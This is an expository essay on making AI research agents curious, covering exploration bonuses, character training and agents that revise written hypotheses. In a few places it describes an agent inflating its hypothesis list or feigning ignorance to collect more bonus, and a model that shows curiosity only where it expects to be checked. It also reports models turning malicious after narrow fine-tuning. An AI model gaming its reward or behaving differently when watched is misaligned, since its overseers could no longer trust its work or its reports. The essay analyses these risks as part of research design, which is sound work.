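As far as the researchers knew, this was the first method to beat the average human at the game without demonstrations or access to the game's internal state. Their best agent often found 22 of the 24 rooms, but it took nearly two billion frames of play. The bonus was not enough for every hard game. In *Pitfall!*, the agent averaged −3 points, compared with 6,464 for humans.

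Burda and colleagues concluded that their bonus handles short-term choices but not plans that coordinate decisions over a long time. To finish the game's first level, the player must pass two locked doors at the end. The level has four keys and six doors, and each key works only once, so the player has to leave easier doors shut and save two keys. The agent hardly ever did this, because opening a door earned an immediate reward. A research agent faces a similar choice when it decides whether to save part of its budget for ablations or use it all on new variants.

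After the agent had collected all the rewards it could reliably get, it stepped on and off disappearing bridges and jumped back and forth over a moving skull, even though there was nothing to find out about the skull. Burda and colleagues think it did this because such dangerous moments are hard to reach and therefore rare in its experience.

### The noisy television

The agent that earned a bonus for errors in predicting the next screen had the worst score in the table, 400. Its behavior shows how rewarding surprise can go wrong. The game sometimes repeated the agent's last action at random, so near a doorway the agent could not predict whether its next step would leave it in one room or take it into the other. It therefore moved back and forth between the two rooms, collecting the bonus each time.

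Researchers call this the noisy-television problem, after Schmidhuber's example of an agent in front of a screen of white noise. Suppose that a dot on the screen turns black (0) or white (1) at random. The best forecast is 0.5, which is wrong by 0.5 every time. Suppose that elsewhere there is a pattern the agent can learn, and that its error on the pattern falls from 0.8 to 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 over four looks. A prediction-error bonus pays the error itself. A learning-progress bonus pays the fall in the error:

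b = previous error − new error

| Look | Noise: error | Noise: progress | Pattern: error | Pattern: progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | – | 0.8 | – |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Total | 2.0 | 0 | 1.7 | 0.7 |

After four looks, the agent has received a larger total prediction-error bonus from the noise than from the pattern, and after a hundred looks its total from the noise is 50. The learning-progress bonus rewards the agent only for looking at the pattern, and only until the agent has learned it.

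More learning doesn't solve the problem. Burda and colleagues point out in their large-scale study that even an agent with a perfect model of its environment keeps earning a bonus equal to the randomness of each outcome, so it will seek out the most random outcomes it can find. They tested this by putting a television in a nine-room maze and giving the agent an action that changed the channel at random. Without a bonus, the agent never found the goal. With a prediction-error bonus and no television, it usually learned to reach the goal every time. Adding the television slowed this learning drastically, although some agents eventually succeeded.

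For a research agent, the equivalent of the television might be a training run that collapses for about half of all random starting values, because the agent can't predict the result however often it repeats the run.

In practice, the random network bonus only partly avoids the problem, even though its puzzle has a fixed answer. *Beyond Surprise* (2023) describes a maze in which the agent carried a television that it could watch at any time. Watching television still earned the highest random network bonus, presumably because the predictor had never seen each new screen of noise. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) had more success with a bonus that adjusts for the estimated amount of pure noise. In a grid of rooms, a television greatly reduced the number of places visited by an agent with an ordinary prediction-error bonus, but it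 hardly affected the agent with the adjusted bonus.

*Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) replaces the fixed target with random draws to make the bonus more consistent. *ExTra* (Hu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) applies a novelty bonus to language models but gives it only for correct answers.

### Learning as the thing worth paying for

Learning progress also goes back to Schmidhuber's 1991 work, and Pierre-Yves Oudeyer, Frédéric Kaplan and Verena Hafner took it up in 2007 for machines that develop on their own. Amayuelas and colleagues, a group that includes Schmidhuber, write that learning progress moved curiosity from "what surprises the agent" to "what the agent is coming to understand". *Driven by Compression Progress* (Schmidhuber, 2008) applies a related principle to science, art, music and jokes. An agent makes compression progress when it finds a shorter description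 of what it has already observed. A scientific law is a shorter description of a table of measurements, which makes the idea attractive as an account of research.

Learning progress was also hard to use. In 2017, Pathak and colleagues knew of no computationally feasible way to measure it, and Burda and colleagues thought the existing methods took too much computation to use at scale. The agent has to compare its errors before and after each new observation. Because those errors fluctuate, it needs many observations to detect a trend. An agent playing a game can get millions of observations, but a research agent may have to train a whole model to get one more.

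The bonus has a further weakness that no amount of computing power would remove, because it rewards learning anything that can be learned. A research agent could earn the bonus by getting steadily better at predicting how long a training run takes from the batch size, while learning nothing more about the 74.0.

### What an ablation is worth in bits

Expected information gain comes closest to paying for an explanation. Instead of a single forecast, the agent holds several hypotheses and a probability for each. Its uncertainty, which information theorists call entropy and write as H, is measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. The value of an experiment is the amount by which it should reduce that uncertainty:

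expected information gain = H before the experiment − average H after it

During training, Houthooft and colleagues reward the agent for how far each actual result moves its beliefs, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Before the result is in, the average reward over the possible results, weighted by how likely the agent thinks each one is, equals the expected fall in uncertainty. Once the agent knows that a television is showing white noise, watching it earns no reward, because the next screen changes none of the agent's beliefs.

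In a simplified version of the image classifier example, the agent knows that exactly one of its three changes produced the whole three-point gain, and it considers each equally likely. An ablation shows without error whether the removed change was responsible. The agent's uncertainty is log₂ 3, or about 1.585 bits. The agent now removes B, the longer training.

- With probability 1/3, accuracy falls back to 71.0 per cent. B was the cause, and no uncertainty remains.
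- With probability 2/3, accuracy stays at 74.0 per cent. A and C remain equally likely, which leaves 1 bit.

The average uncertainty after the experiment is 2/3 × 1 = 0.667 bits. The ablation therefore removes an average of 1.585 − 0.667 = 0.918 bits, or 58% of the initial uncertainty. If B is not the cause, a second ablation identifies what is.

Now suppose the agent notices a training run taking twice as long as the day before, for reasons to do with the shared computer. This may be the most surprising event of the project, and a prediction-error bonus that covered running times would give a large reward for it. But the delay is just as likely whether A, B or C caused the gain, so the agent's probabilities don't change and the information gain is zero.

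The best argument that a bonus could produce the habit of running ablations is that adding it to the task reward changes what the agent should do, even when the extra run can't raise the score. If each run subtracts 0.2 points from the agent's reward, the ablation loses 0.2 points under a pure outcome reward. With an information bonus, it increases the total reward once the bonus weight β exceeds about 0.22 points per bit.

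The bonus can also reward dull work, which a novelty bonus does not. Suppose that ablations are noisy, so that each one gives the right answer about B only 80 per cent of the time. One run is then worth about 0.25 bits instead of 0.92. Repeating the same run is worth another 0.17 bits on average, because the agent is still unsure of the answer. The reward shrinks as the agent becomes confident, until another repeat is no longer worth running, which is about when a careful scientist would stop.

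Experiments also support the information bonus, though only in simple simulated machines. Houthooft and colleagues tested agents on three tasks that gave a reward only on success: getting the car out of the valley, swinging a pole upright, and making a simulated cheetah run five units forward. Agents that explored by adding random noise to their movements almost never succeeded. Agents with a prediction-error bonus also did poorly, while those with the information bonus succeeded in most cases.

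The order was different when agents learned from images. In the maze with the vest, Pathak and colleagues report an average score of 46 per cent for an agent with the information bonus and 100 per cent for their own. The comparison is loose, because the two agents used different learning algorithms and the lower figure comes from another group's work, but the result fits a known difficulty. To compute information gain exactly, an agent has to work out how each observation changes the probability of every possible model of its environment. This is infeasible for a neural network, so Houthooft and colleagues used an approximation.

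Using counts instead only partly solves the difficulty. Bellemare and colleagues proved that, for a broad class of models, the information gain from a state never exceeds one divided by its pseudo-count, so an agent can learn little from a state it has seen often. But the bound sets no minimum. An experiment with a pseudo-count near zero may be highly informative or completely uninformative, and a count bonus is the same in both cases.

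None of this machinery is needed for three named hypotheses, because the calculation takes a few lines. The hard part is listing the right hypotheses.

### Who writes the list of hypotheses

Like written instructions, the bonus covers only the questions that somebody thought of beforehand. The calculation above allowed only for causes A, B and C, and the near-copies of training images in the test set were not among them. Once the agent knows that longer training produced the gain, no question on that list remains open, so the mechanism probe that would expose memorisation is worth zero bits. If someone adds two equally likely explanations, general learning and memorisation, and the probe separates them perfectly, it is worth one bit.

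The list can also be wrong, and the agent can then earn the bonus for a false conclusion. If A and C overlap, so that either one alone produces the whole gain, removing A leaves accuracy at 74.0, and so does removing C. An agent that assumes a single cause would wrongly conclude that B was responsible, reduce its uncertainty to zero and collect the full 1.585 bits.

The agent must also predict the right thing. In a game, it can always predict the next screen. Houthooft and colleagues' hypotheses covered everything about how their simulated machines moved, which suited tasks where any knowledge of movement might help. A research agent with an equally broad target would be rewarded even for learning why the shared computer was slow. Amayuelas and colleagues observe that an open-ended project does not come with a prediction target, so the agent has to decide which hypotheses or mechanisms are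 worth understanding. The kind of agent they propose would make that decision itself, but when an agent is trained with a bonus, whoever designs the reward has to make the cause of the result the prediction target.

Letting the agent write its own list of causes would solve one problem, but an agent rewarded for reducing its uncertainty could then increase its reward by claiming more uncertainty at the start. It could add five absurd causes to the three serious ones, call all eight equally likely, and raise the total available reward from 1.585 bits to 3. It could also pretend not to know things it learned before the project began, such as that longer training can sometimes help, and be rewarded for rediscovering them. Amayuelas and colleagues warn that improvement from a language model's earlier training can be mistaken for learning from the current task.

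A smaller problem is that the agent has to gather new images before it can test for memorisation, and it learns nothing about the cause of the gain while gathering them. If it considered only the bonus for its next step, it would never start. Bellemare and colleagues cite a proof that the optimal strategy is to maximise the sum of future information gains rather than the immediate gain. Reinforcement learning can train an agent to maximise that sum, but the agent that failed to save its keys shows how hard this is in practice.

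Developers could meet these conditions in their own training tasks. They could plant a known cause in each task, list plausible alternatives, and reward the agent according to how much its experiments raised the probability assigned to the true cause. This would also remove the reward for confident mistakes. The agent would then need to keep investigating this way in real projects, where the cause is unknown and there is no list of alternatives or bonus.

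### Habits that outlast the bonus

Pathak and colleagues ran an early test of whether behaviour learned from a bonus persists without it. They stopped training the agent that had learned the first level of *Super Mario Bros.* from the prediction-error bonus alone, and had it play two new levels. They compared it with agents trained from scratch on each new level and with a copy of the first agent that continued training there. Both kinds of training lasted equally long and used only the bonus.

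| Mean distance covered | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|
| First-level agent with no further training | 32 | 319 |
| First-level agent after training on the new level | 466 | 98 |
| Agent trained from scratch on the new level | 400 | 12 |

On level 3, the agent with no further training did far better than one that had trained there from the beginning. Its behaviour did not depend on a bonus arriving at every step, as the case for training research agents this way requires. On level 2, it made almost no progress. Pathak and colleagues attribute the difference to appearance, because levels 1 and 3 take place in daylight and level 2 at night. After some training on level 2, the agent overtook the one that had started from scratch.

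More training on level 3 made the agent worse. It could not get past one point in the level and had already learned to predict everything before it, so the bonus fell almost to zero and its behaviour slowly deteriorated. Pathak and colleagues compare this to boredom. Developers who kept a research agent on tasks it had already worked out would risk the same decline.

The habit therefore lasted where the new level looked like the old one. Research projects differ in more than appearance, although a language model that has read widely may recognise an unexplained result in many forms. The test also measured only distance, and an agent could travel far in a new level either because it still sought unfamiliar places or because it had become good at running and jumping.

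## The case for training curiosity as a character trait

The designer of an exploration bonus has to decide in advance what it rewards. Training curiosity as a character trait might work without that decision. A model that is curious about why things are true should check its results even in situations the designer didn't foresee, as a curious scientist does without separate instructions for each kind of error.

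The AI researcher Richard Ngo makes a general version of this argument in *Aligning to Virtues*. He regards virtues as more flexible versions of rules. A person who obeys a rule against lying can still mislead people with true statements, but someone who has internalised honesty will try to make sure that others understand correctly. Similarly, an agent could obey a rule about ablations without asking how longer training had raised the accuracy. Ngo accepts that the main drawback of virtues is that they leave an AI system more room to decide for itself, which makes it harder for developers to tell whether their training has worked.

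### How Anthropic trains a trait

Claude 3 was the first of Anthropic's language models to go through character training. Anthropic's *Claude’s Character* (2024) describes the procedure:

1. Researchers write a list of traits in the first person. One trait, for example, is that Claude likes to look at things from many perspectives but isn't afraid to disagree.
2. Claude generates messages that a person might send and that are relevant to a trait, such as questions about values.
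3. With the traits in view, Claude writes several responses to each message.
4. Claude ranks its own responses by how well they fit its character.
5. The researchers train a preference model on these rankings, so that it learns to predict which responses fit best.

Constitutional AI, the method Anthropic adapted here, uses the preference model's scores as the reward in reinforcement learning, so the reward depends on how well a response fits a written description. People do not label the responses, but Anthropic's researchers closely check how each trait changes the model's behaviour.

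Suppose the list included the trait "I want to know why a result holds before I rely on it". Claude might generate a message from a user who has made three changes to a program, gained three points of accuracy and wants help writing up the result. Claude could respond by polishing the user's paragraph, or by asking which change was responsible and suggesting ablations, in which the user removes each change in turn. If Claude consistently ranked the second kind of response higher, training would make it more likely to suggest ablations to users, but wouldn't guarantee that it ran them in its own projects.

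In 2024, Anthropic wanted to encourage traits in Claude that included curiosity, open-mindedness and thoughtfulness. It explained curiosity mainly as an interest in the views and values of the people Claude talks to, which differs from an interest in experimental results. But it also expected traits to have wide effects, including on how a model reacts to new and difficult situations. The only evidence it offered that the training worked was that many people found Claude 3 more engaging to talk to, which it thought might be partly due to character training.

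### Eleven personas, none of them curious

AI companies don't disclose the full details of their character training, so Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (*Open Character Training*, 2025) published a version that anyone can inspect. They used it to give three small models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B) 11 different personas each. A persona is the character a model presents in its responses, and these included humorous, poetic, loving and deliberately malicious ones.

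For each persona, the researchers wrote a constitution of about ten first-person statements. For each statement, they wrote five prompts and had another model generate 45 more, which made about 500 prompts per persona.

In the first stage of training, a stronger model, GLM 4.5 Air, answered each prompt with the constitution in its instructions, and the small model answered the same prompt without it. The researchers then trained the small model on these pairs using direct preference optimisation, which made the stronger model's responses more likely relative to its own and didn't require a separate preference model. They left the constitution out of the training examples, so the small model learned to show the character without being told to.

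In the second stage, the model generated text about its own character. It answered ten reflective prompts 1,000 times each, including a request for a Wikipedia-style biography of itself, and held 2,000 conversations with a copy of itself. The nonchalant version of Llama wrote in one biography that its name was short for "Low-key Language Assistant Meta AI". The researchers fine-tuned the model on all 12,000 transcripts so that it would learn details of the character that the constitution did not specify.

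Models' descriptions of their own personalities are a poor guide to how they come across, so Maiya and colleagues measured the models' choices instead. They offered a model two traits from a list of 144, such as pedantic and supportive, and told it to adopt one without saying which. The model then answered a message from a real user, and GLM 4.5 Air judged which trait it had adopted. From 25,000 responses, they calculated an Elo score for each trait, like a chess player's rating based on wins and losses.

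Before training, the three models, each from a different developer, ranked the traits differently. The average rank correlation between them was 0.44, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relationship. Training on the loving persona, which was defined in a page of written statements, raised the correlation to 0.87 and brought the models close to the same character. The training also made the models less inclined to choose opposing traits such as arrogance, although the constitutions focused on desired behaviour. Maiya and colleagues take this as a sign that the models learned the intent of a constitution as well as its specific statements.

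None of the 11 personas is a curious one. The mathematical persona comes closest, with an enthusiasm for "mathematical curiosity and intellectual exploration", but its constitution is mostly about patterns, precision and analogies. "Curious" is one of the 144 traits in the test, so researchers could use the test to see whether a persona made a model more inclined to choose curiosity. The test would measure a preference for answering users in a curious manner, not for running experiments. Maiya and colleagues think character training has the greatest potential for curiosity, wisdom and open-mindedness, but that is a hope for later work.

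### What Claude's constitution asks for

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, published in January 2026, describes the character and values the company wants Claude to have. Anthropic hopes Claude will have "an intellectual curiosity that delights in learning and discussing ideas across every domain". The passage, which is about the character Claude should show in its interactions, also mentions warmth and playful wit. In another passage, Anthropic encourages Claude to be curious about its own existence. Both passages are mainly about ideas and discussion, and Anthropic does not ask Claude to test anything in either.

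The constitution's passages on honesty are more relevant to research. Anthropic describes honesty as partly "continually tracking the truth and refusing to deceive yourself". An agent that credits all three of its changes with the gain, without checking, has arguably deceived itself. Anthropic also wants Claude to express neither more nor less confidence than it has. An agent could meet that standard just by reporting that it doesn't know which change mattered. The agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues similarly answered reviewers' objections with caveats instead of better experiments. Only curiosity would give an agent a reason to go beyond the caveat that honesty requires and run an ablation to find out which change mattered.

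Anthropic's constitution for Claude connects curiosity mainly with conversation. The constitution also covers research, and Anthropic writes there that it would love Claude to see itself as "an exceptional alignment researcher in its own right", but the motive it describes is care about making AI systems safe. Maiya and colleagues note that OpenAI also trains its models to fit a published document, the Model Spec, which lists desired behavioural traits.

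*Listing the virtues from Claude's "Constitution"*, a 2026 blog post, places curiosity among the document's intellectual virtues, with insight and epistemic rigour. Its writer found little sign of perseverance, resolve or taste, all of which a researcher needs to get from an interesting question to an answer. This is one reader's classification, but it suggests that a model could fit the constitution's description well and still give up on a question too early. The builders of Agon listed premature abandonment and a lack of taste among their system's failures.

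### Why narrow training might have broad effects

Anthropic generally prefers cultivating judgment and values to imposing strict rules. It acknowledges that rules are more predictable and their violations easier to spot, but says they often fail to anticipate every situation. It also thinks that training even a narrow behaviour often has "broad effects on the model's understanding of who Claude is". In its example, if Claude had to recommend professional help whenever a conversation turned emotional, even when this did not help the person, it might conclude that it is the kind of entity that cares more about protecting itself than about the person's needs.

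The same reasoning would apply to research. An agent required to include an ablation in every report, even when it was pointless, might come to see itself as a researcher who completes checklists. An agent rewarded only for test scores might learn that nothing else matters. An agent trained to care about explanations might still look for them when working on problems its developers had never considered.

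Anthropic presents this as its current understanding and illustrates it with a hypothetical case. Much of the experimental evidence for broad effects comes from training that went wrong. *Side Effects of Character Training*, an anonymous preprint from 2026, describes experiments in which models fine-tuned on insecure code or bad medical advice became malicious in unrelated situations. Narrow training can clearly have broad effects, but these experiments do not show that developers can choose what those effects will be.

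The constitution may not fully apply to a model built specifically for research. Anthropic wrote it for its mainline, general-access models and says that some of its specialised models don't fully fit it.

### The argument in three premises

The case for training curiosity as a trait can be set out as follows:

1. Human writing links curiosity to investigative habits, so a language model learns the link from its training text.
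2. Character training can select a persona that includes the link.
3. The persona persists through a long task.

If all three are true, a model trained to be curious should investigate its results without being told to. None of the studies described here tests the whole argument, and the evidence is stronger for some parts than for others.

The link between curiosity and investigation is plausible but untested. Biographies of scientists often describe curious people who repeat measurements and take things apart, but people also write about curiosity as restlessness. In *Open Character Training*, the constitution for the impulsive persona mentions digressions "driven by enthusiasm and curiosity rather than careful planning". Asked about its familiarity with differential geometry, the impulsive version of Llama jumped from curved surfaces to black holes to machine learning. This resembles what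 Berlyne called diversive curiosity, while a research agent needs specific curiosity, which stays with one question. Training a model to be "curious" could produce either. Developers could reduce the risk of diversive curiosity by describing the wish for an explanation in the constitution instead of relying on the word "curious".

Maiya and colleagues provide partial evidence that training can select the right persona. They showed that it can reliably change a model's character, including traits outside the written list, but they did not test curiosity. They also describe character training as changing the manner of a response more than its content. When a user on their last day in New York asked for a landmark to visit, the mathematical version of Llama recommended a library reading room and admired its geometric proportions. A curious persona might similarly add expressions of interest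 to a report without changing the experiments behind it.

Character training can change the content of a model's answers when the training examples differ in content. The constitution for the malicious persona specified plausible but misleading advice, and the training examples contained subtle errors. Llama's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 67.4 to 53.9 per cent after it was trained on them. Developers who want a curious agent would therefore probably do better to train it on examples of experiments than on examples of conversation.

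None of these studies tested whether a persona persists through a long task, but there is some evidence from short exchanges. Maiya and colleagues told their models to drop any role-play and answer naturally, then used a classifier to identify the persona from each response. On average, the trained personas persisted better than personas created by a prompt.

In a second test, the original model gave the first answer in its usual helpful style, and the trained model then responded to "Tell me more". The classifier's accuracy score (1 is perfect) was between 0.86 and 0.95, depending on the model, compared with 0.66 to 0.84 without the second stage of training. The self-generated material used in that stage evidently helped the model keep its persona after an answer in a different style. But a research agent may take hundreds of steps, mostly working with code and error messages, and this test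 doesn't show whether a trait affects an agent's actions at all.

### Compliance without curiosity

A reader commenting on *Listing the virtues from Claude’s “Constitution”* argues that character training cannot produce virtue. In the reader's view, real virtues emerge from practice under the right conditions, but character training "hands the model a list and optimizes for compliance", which turns the virtues described in the constitution into rules.

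This objection matters for a research agent because in Anthropic's procedure, Claude ranks written responses by how well they fit a trait. A sentence expressing fascination with the three-point gain takes almost no effort to write, while an ablation takes a training run. If both score well, the model may learn only to write the sentence. Or it might learn to run ablations only where it expects someone to look for them. It would then seem curious in tests but still miss the near-copies of training images.

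Anthropic addressed part of this objection in 2024, when it wrote that it wanted to nudge Claude's general behaviour towards its traits rather than have Claude treat them as rules. In the constitution, Anthropic explains the reasons for its guidance and hopes that Claude will come to regard the values as its own. Despite these aims, the training could still produce a model that merely complies.

Another commenter thinks the objection misdescribes the current method. The older constitutions were lists of short principles, whereas the new one is a continuous document. The commenter guesses that Claude learns mainly by training on the text itself, before any ranking of responses. Such a model would have learned its character from reading, much as it learned everything else. Anthropic says the document plays a crucial role in training, which is consistent with this guess but does not confirm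 it.

Another reply is that training strengthens the reasoning behind a response as well as the response. For example, a model in training that talks to a simulated suicidal user may reason that its developers want a standard hotline message, while wishing it could offer deeper help. If it sends the message and receives a reward, training reinforces both the compliance and the wish.

Applied to research, this means that a model that proposes an ablation because it wants the answer would become more inclined to want answers, while one that proposes it because its trainers expect it would become better at guessing their expectations. The commenter accepts that the effect depends on the model's starting attitude. The reply therefore shows that optimising for a list could produce a real disposition, but not that it will.

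*Open Character Training* somewhat supports the defenders. A model that had learned only to obey the listed statements would not be expected to change its preferences among unlisted traits, and it might have dropped the persona when told to stop role-playing. But these tests measured how the models answered users, so they cannot rule out that a model is consistently curious in conversation but incurious in its experiments.

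Later training may threaten curiosity more than compliance does. In a comment on *Aligning to Virtues*, one reader argues that reinforcement learning corrodes virtue by wearing down any inclination to resist temptation. A research agent faces such a temptation whenever it could use its remaining budget to raise its score instead of explaining a result. If developers later trained a curious model on outcome rewards, they would repeatedly reward it for giving in. They could repeat the character training afterwards or mix the two kinds of training, but they would need to check that the model was still curious.

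### Traits that come along uninvited

The other main objection is that training one trait can change others. *Side Effects of Character Training* measures this with the 11 personas that Maiya and colleagues released for Qwen 2.5 7B. Pairs of models responded to moral dilemmas, and a third model judged which response fitted a given constitution better, without knowing which models had written them. The researchers combined many such judgments into an Elo score for each model on each constitution:

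Elo = 1500 + 400 × log₁₀(N × t)

Here N is the number of models and t is the share of the judges' overall trust that a model receives. A gain of 156 points therefore means that the model's share is about 2.5 times the original model's.

| Persona trained | Constitution used for scoring | Change from original model (Elo) |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 11 | Its own | +156 |
| Sycophantic | Its own | +241 |
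| Mathematical | Its own | +223 |
| Misaligned (malicious) | Its own | +115 |
| Goodness | Its own | +15 |
| Sarcastic | Misaligned | +140 |
| Misaligned | Sarcastic | +52 |

Training usually produced the intended trait. But the sarcastic model also scored higher for misalignment than the model the researchers had trained to be malicious, although the sarcasm constitution specifies only irony and gentle mockery. Every persona, even the loving one, lowered the model's goodness score, except the goodness persona. According to the preprint, this is because Qwen's developers had already trained it to be helpful, harmless and honest, so almost any further change was likely to lower that score.

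Maiya and colleagues report little effect on general capabilities except from the malicious persona. In their figures, though, Qwen's score on TruthfulQA also fell from 54.7 to 47.4 per cent after training on the loving persona. TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. Llama's score hardly changed and Gemma's rose slightly, but a loss like Qwen's would be a serious side effect in a model whose job is to find out what is true.

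Defenders can reply that developers can detect and limit such effects. Anthropic's researchers check how each trait changes the model, and a developer could score a new persona on many constitutions before releasing it. Prompts also help, since in the preprint an instruction to be loving undid most of the malice and sarcasm in the models trained on those personas.

Creating a persona with a prompt alone avoided the connection between sarcasm and malice, but it was less reliable than training. The mathematical prompt lowered the model's score on its own constitution by 26 points, while training raised it by 223.

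The evidence for side effects is also limited. The main results come from one small model responding to moral dilemmas, so they provide little evidence about research. The scoring method also assumes that a model that fits a constitution well is a good judge of it. The preprint acknowledges that this assumption may fail for misalignment, because a malicious model may not judge honestly.

Defenders of character training can't dismiss side effects altogether, because their own argument depends on training in one trait changing others. They expect a model that learns to be curious to also become more careful with evidence, even if nobody trains it to run ablations. The sarcastic model shows that traits can change together, but also that developers may not foresee which ones will. Training for curiosity might make a model more rigorous or make it digress like the impulsive persona. Researchers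 could start to find out by training a curious persona in the same way and scoring it on the other constitutions.

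## The case for agents that predict, test and update as they work

Exploration bonuses and character training both take effect before a project starts. Amayuelas and colleagues want curiosity to operate during the project, when the agent chooses its next experiment. They argue that current language-model agents explore stochastically, varying what they try without picking the trials that would teach them most.

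Once its training has ended, a language model is a fixed function from a context (all the text in front of it) to probabilities for the next piece of text. A developer can make the output more random, keep the best of several answers, search a tree of reasoning paths or retrieve extra documents. These change what goes into the function or how the system samples from it, but not the function itself. Amayuelas and colleagues call this interaction-level exploration and contrast it with model-level adaptation, in which some part of the system that predicts the environment improves as results arrive. That part could be a second network, a memory or a list of written hypotheses, so they judge the whole system, not just the language model.

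### Five requirements

An agent meets their first four requirements if it predicts how its environment will respond to its actions, improves those predictions from what it observes during the task, chooses actions it expects to improve them, and keeps the improvement after the observations have left its context. They call this task-driven curiosity. Open-ended curiosity also requires the agent to choose for itself what to investigate.

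Their example compares two versions of an agent that studies a new material. The stochastic version generates varied hypotheses, tests them in arbitrary order and adds the failures to its context. The curious version keeps several competing hypotheses, works out what each predicts for every candidate experiment, runs the most informative experiment and uses the result to help choose the next one.

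Suppose the material is an alloy that cracks in the cold, and the agent thinks an impurity and overly fast cooling are equally likely causes. Repeating the test at a lower temperature would not change its beliefs, because both hypotheses predict cracks. Instead, it could cast a purer batch and cool it just as fast. That batch has a 10 per cent chance of cracking if the impurity is the cause, and a 90 per cent chance if fast cooling is. If it cracks, the probability that cooling is the cause rises from 50 to 90 per cent, and the agent investigates cooling next. The stochastic agent might run the same experiment, but only by chance.

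In the classifier project, predicting the environment means forecasting a run's accuracy before starting it. For the run without longer training, the agent might forecast about 71 per cent if longer training caused the gain and about 74 per cent if it did not. The forecast must be about the classifier, so a bonus computed on the model's own text doesn't qualify. Written forecasts would also help an agent that fails to notice anomalies. In the Agon project, a robot never touched its target. If the agent had forecast contact, simply comparing that forecast with the result would have revealed the problem.

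Once the agent sees the result of 71.3, its forecasts for other runs should improve. It should now expect longer training alone to reach nearly 74. This improvement has to come from the result, not from the model's earlier training. Forecasting achieves little if the agent doesn't update, as with the agent that submitted the isopropyl ester despite what its own simulation showed.

The requirement that an agent act to learn would make it run the ablation unasked. It would try the run without longer training before one with an arbitrary new batch size, because the explanations predict different results for the first run. Amayuelas and colleagues accept prediction error, information gain or learning progress as a measure of an experiment's value. They leave open how an agent should weigh that value against the task its user gave it, which is the same problem as choosing the weight β for an exploration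 bonus.

An agent needs to retain what it learns because projects outlast context windows. If it learns on Monday that a new loss function adds only 0.1 points, it should not recommend that function on Thursday, when the log has dropped out of its context. Amayuelas and colleagues do not consider storage alone enough. Reflexion, which saves an agent's reflections on its failures, and Voyager, which builds a library of reusable code, both keep information between attempts. But neither scores its predictions about the environment, so neither can choose actions that would improve those predictions.

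The fifth requirement matches the research habits less closely. An agent that met only the first four could keep getting better at guessing which settings score well without ever asking what caused the gain, so something has to make it try to predict the cause. But Amayuelas and colleagues set the fifth requirement much higher than that. They want agents that can eventually propose their own benchmarks and problem domains, and they judge that even ambitious systems such as The AI Scientist and AlphaEvolve fall short, because humans frame the problems. An agent that asks why the 74.0 holds would be between these two levels, choosing its own question within a project somebody else set up, and none of the five requirements specifically covers that.

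### Four behavioural tests

Anyone can check a system's design against the requirements if its parts are open to inspection. For systems whose relevant computation may be hidden inside a network, Amayuelas and colleagues propose a behavioural test for each of the first four requirements.

| Requirement | Test | What could pass without seeking an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the environment | The agent forecasts the outcome of an action, and the tester scores the forecast against the real outcome | A model that has read that longer training usually helps |
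| Update from interaction | After a controlled set of observations, the agent's error on unseen outcomes falls by more than that of an agent without them | A model that learns from results in its context but never goes looking for any |
| Act to learn | Among actions of similar value to the task, the agent prefers the more informative one, and the preference disappears when the tester removes the intrinsic signal | An agent that investigates only when it costs nothing |
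| Retain the improvement | Forecasts stay accurate when the tester clears the context, but not when the tester also wipes the agent's stored state | An agent that keeps a good notes file |

Passing the tests would show that a system behaves as required, but not where or how it makes its predictions. Amayuelas and colleagues say that until somebody runs the tests on such a system, the right conclusion is that nobody has demonstrated curiosity in it. This is more cautious than their headline claim that current agents are not curious.

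The test for acting to learn comes closest to the habit of running ablations. A tester could offer the agent a choice between the run without longer training and the run with the odd batch size, where both use the same resources and neither affects the score. The second half of the test, removing the intrinsic signal, is harder because the tester has to know where the signal is. In a system with an explicit bonus, it is a term in the reward. In a language model that has come to prefer explanations without such a bonus, the preference may be spread through the weights, and the tests are meant for this kind of system. The tests also don't cover the fifth requirement, so an agent could pass all four by investigating well whatever it is told to investigate.

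### Written theories that a model revises

Amayuelas and colleagues count three existing systems as partial successes. The one that meets all four task-driven requirements, by their reckoning, comes from Levy, Colas and colleagues (2025), in *WorldLLM*, who improved a language model's predictions without changing its weights. Their system has three parts:

- The Statistician is a language model that reads the current state of a text game, an action and a list of hypotheses about how the game works. It gives a probability for what happens next.
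- The Scientist, which uses the same small model (Phi-3-mini), rewrites the hypotheses after seeing recent events, including those the old hypotheses predicted worst.
- The Experimenter is a small network, trained by reinforcement learning, that plays the game to find events the Statistician predicts badly.

Each set of hypotheses gets a score, the sum of the log-probabilities that the Statistician assigns to what happened. The Scientist makes five proposals in each round. The system always accepts a proposal that scores higher than the current set. It accepts a worse one with probability e^(−d), where d is the drop in score, so the chance is 37 per cent for a drop of 1 and 0.7 per cent for a drop of 5. This rule, the Metropolis algorithm, gives the search some chance of leaving a mediocre theory that small changes can't improve.

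In the game, watering a seed produces a plant, feeding a plant to a small herbivore makes it grow, and a big herbivore needs two plants. Levy and colleagues ran 400 rounds with each of several Experimenters and then checked how often the real outcome was among the three the Statistician ranked most likely.

| How the system chose its experiments | Plant grows (%) | Small herbivore grows (%) | Big herbivore grows (%) |
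|---|---|---|---|
| No hypotheses in the prompt | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Random actions | 18 | 0 | 4 |
| Bonus for prediction error | 74 | 2 | 29 |
| Bonus for learning progress on single events | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Bonus for learning progress averaged by type of event | 40 | 2 | 8 |
| Script that moves from easy to hard events | 85 | 60 | 54 |

The hypotheses helped, and so did choosing experiments by prediction error, although the test contained only 12, 6 and 3 events of these kinds and results varied widely between runs. It is more surprising that learning progress failed, since in theory it is the better bonus. It gave a reward only when the Statistician's predictions changed between rounds, and they changed only when the system accepted new hypotheses. The acceptance rate fell from about 20 per cent at the start to about 2 per cent, so the reward was nearly always zero and the Experimenter returned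 to random play. A research agent that rarely revises its theory would have the same problem.

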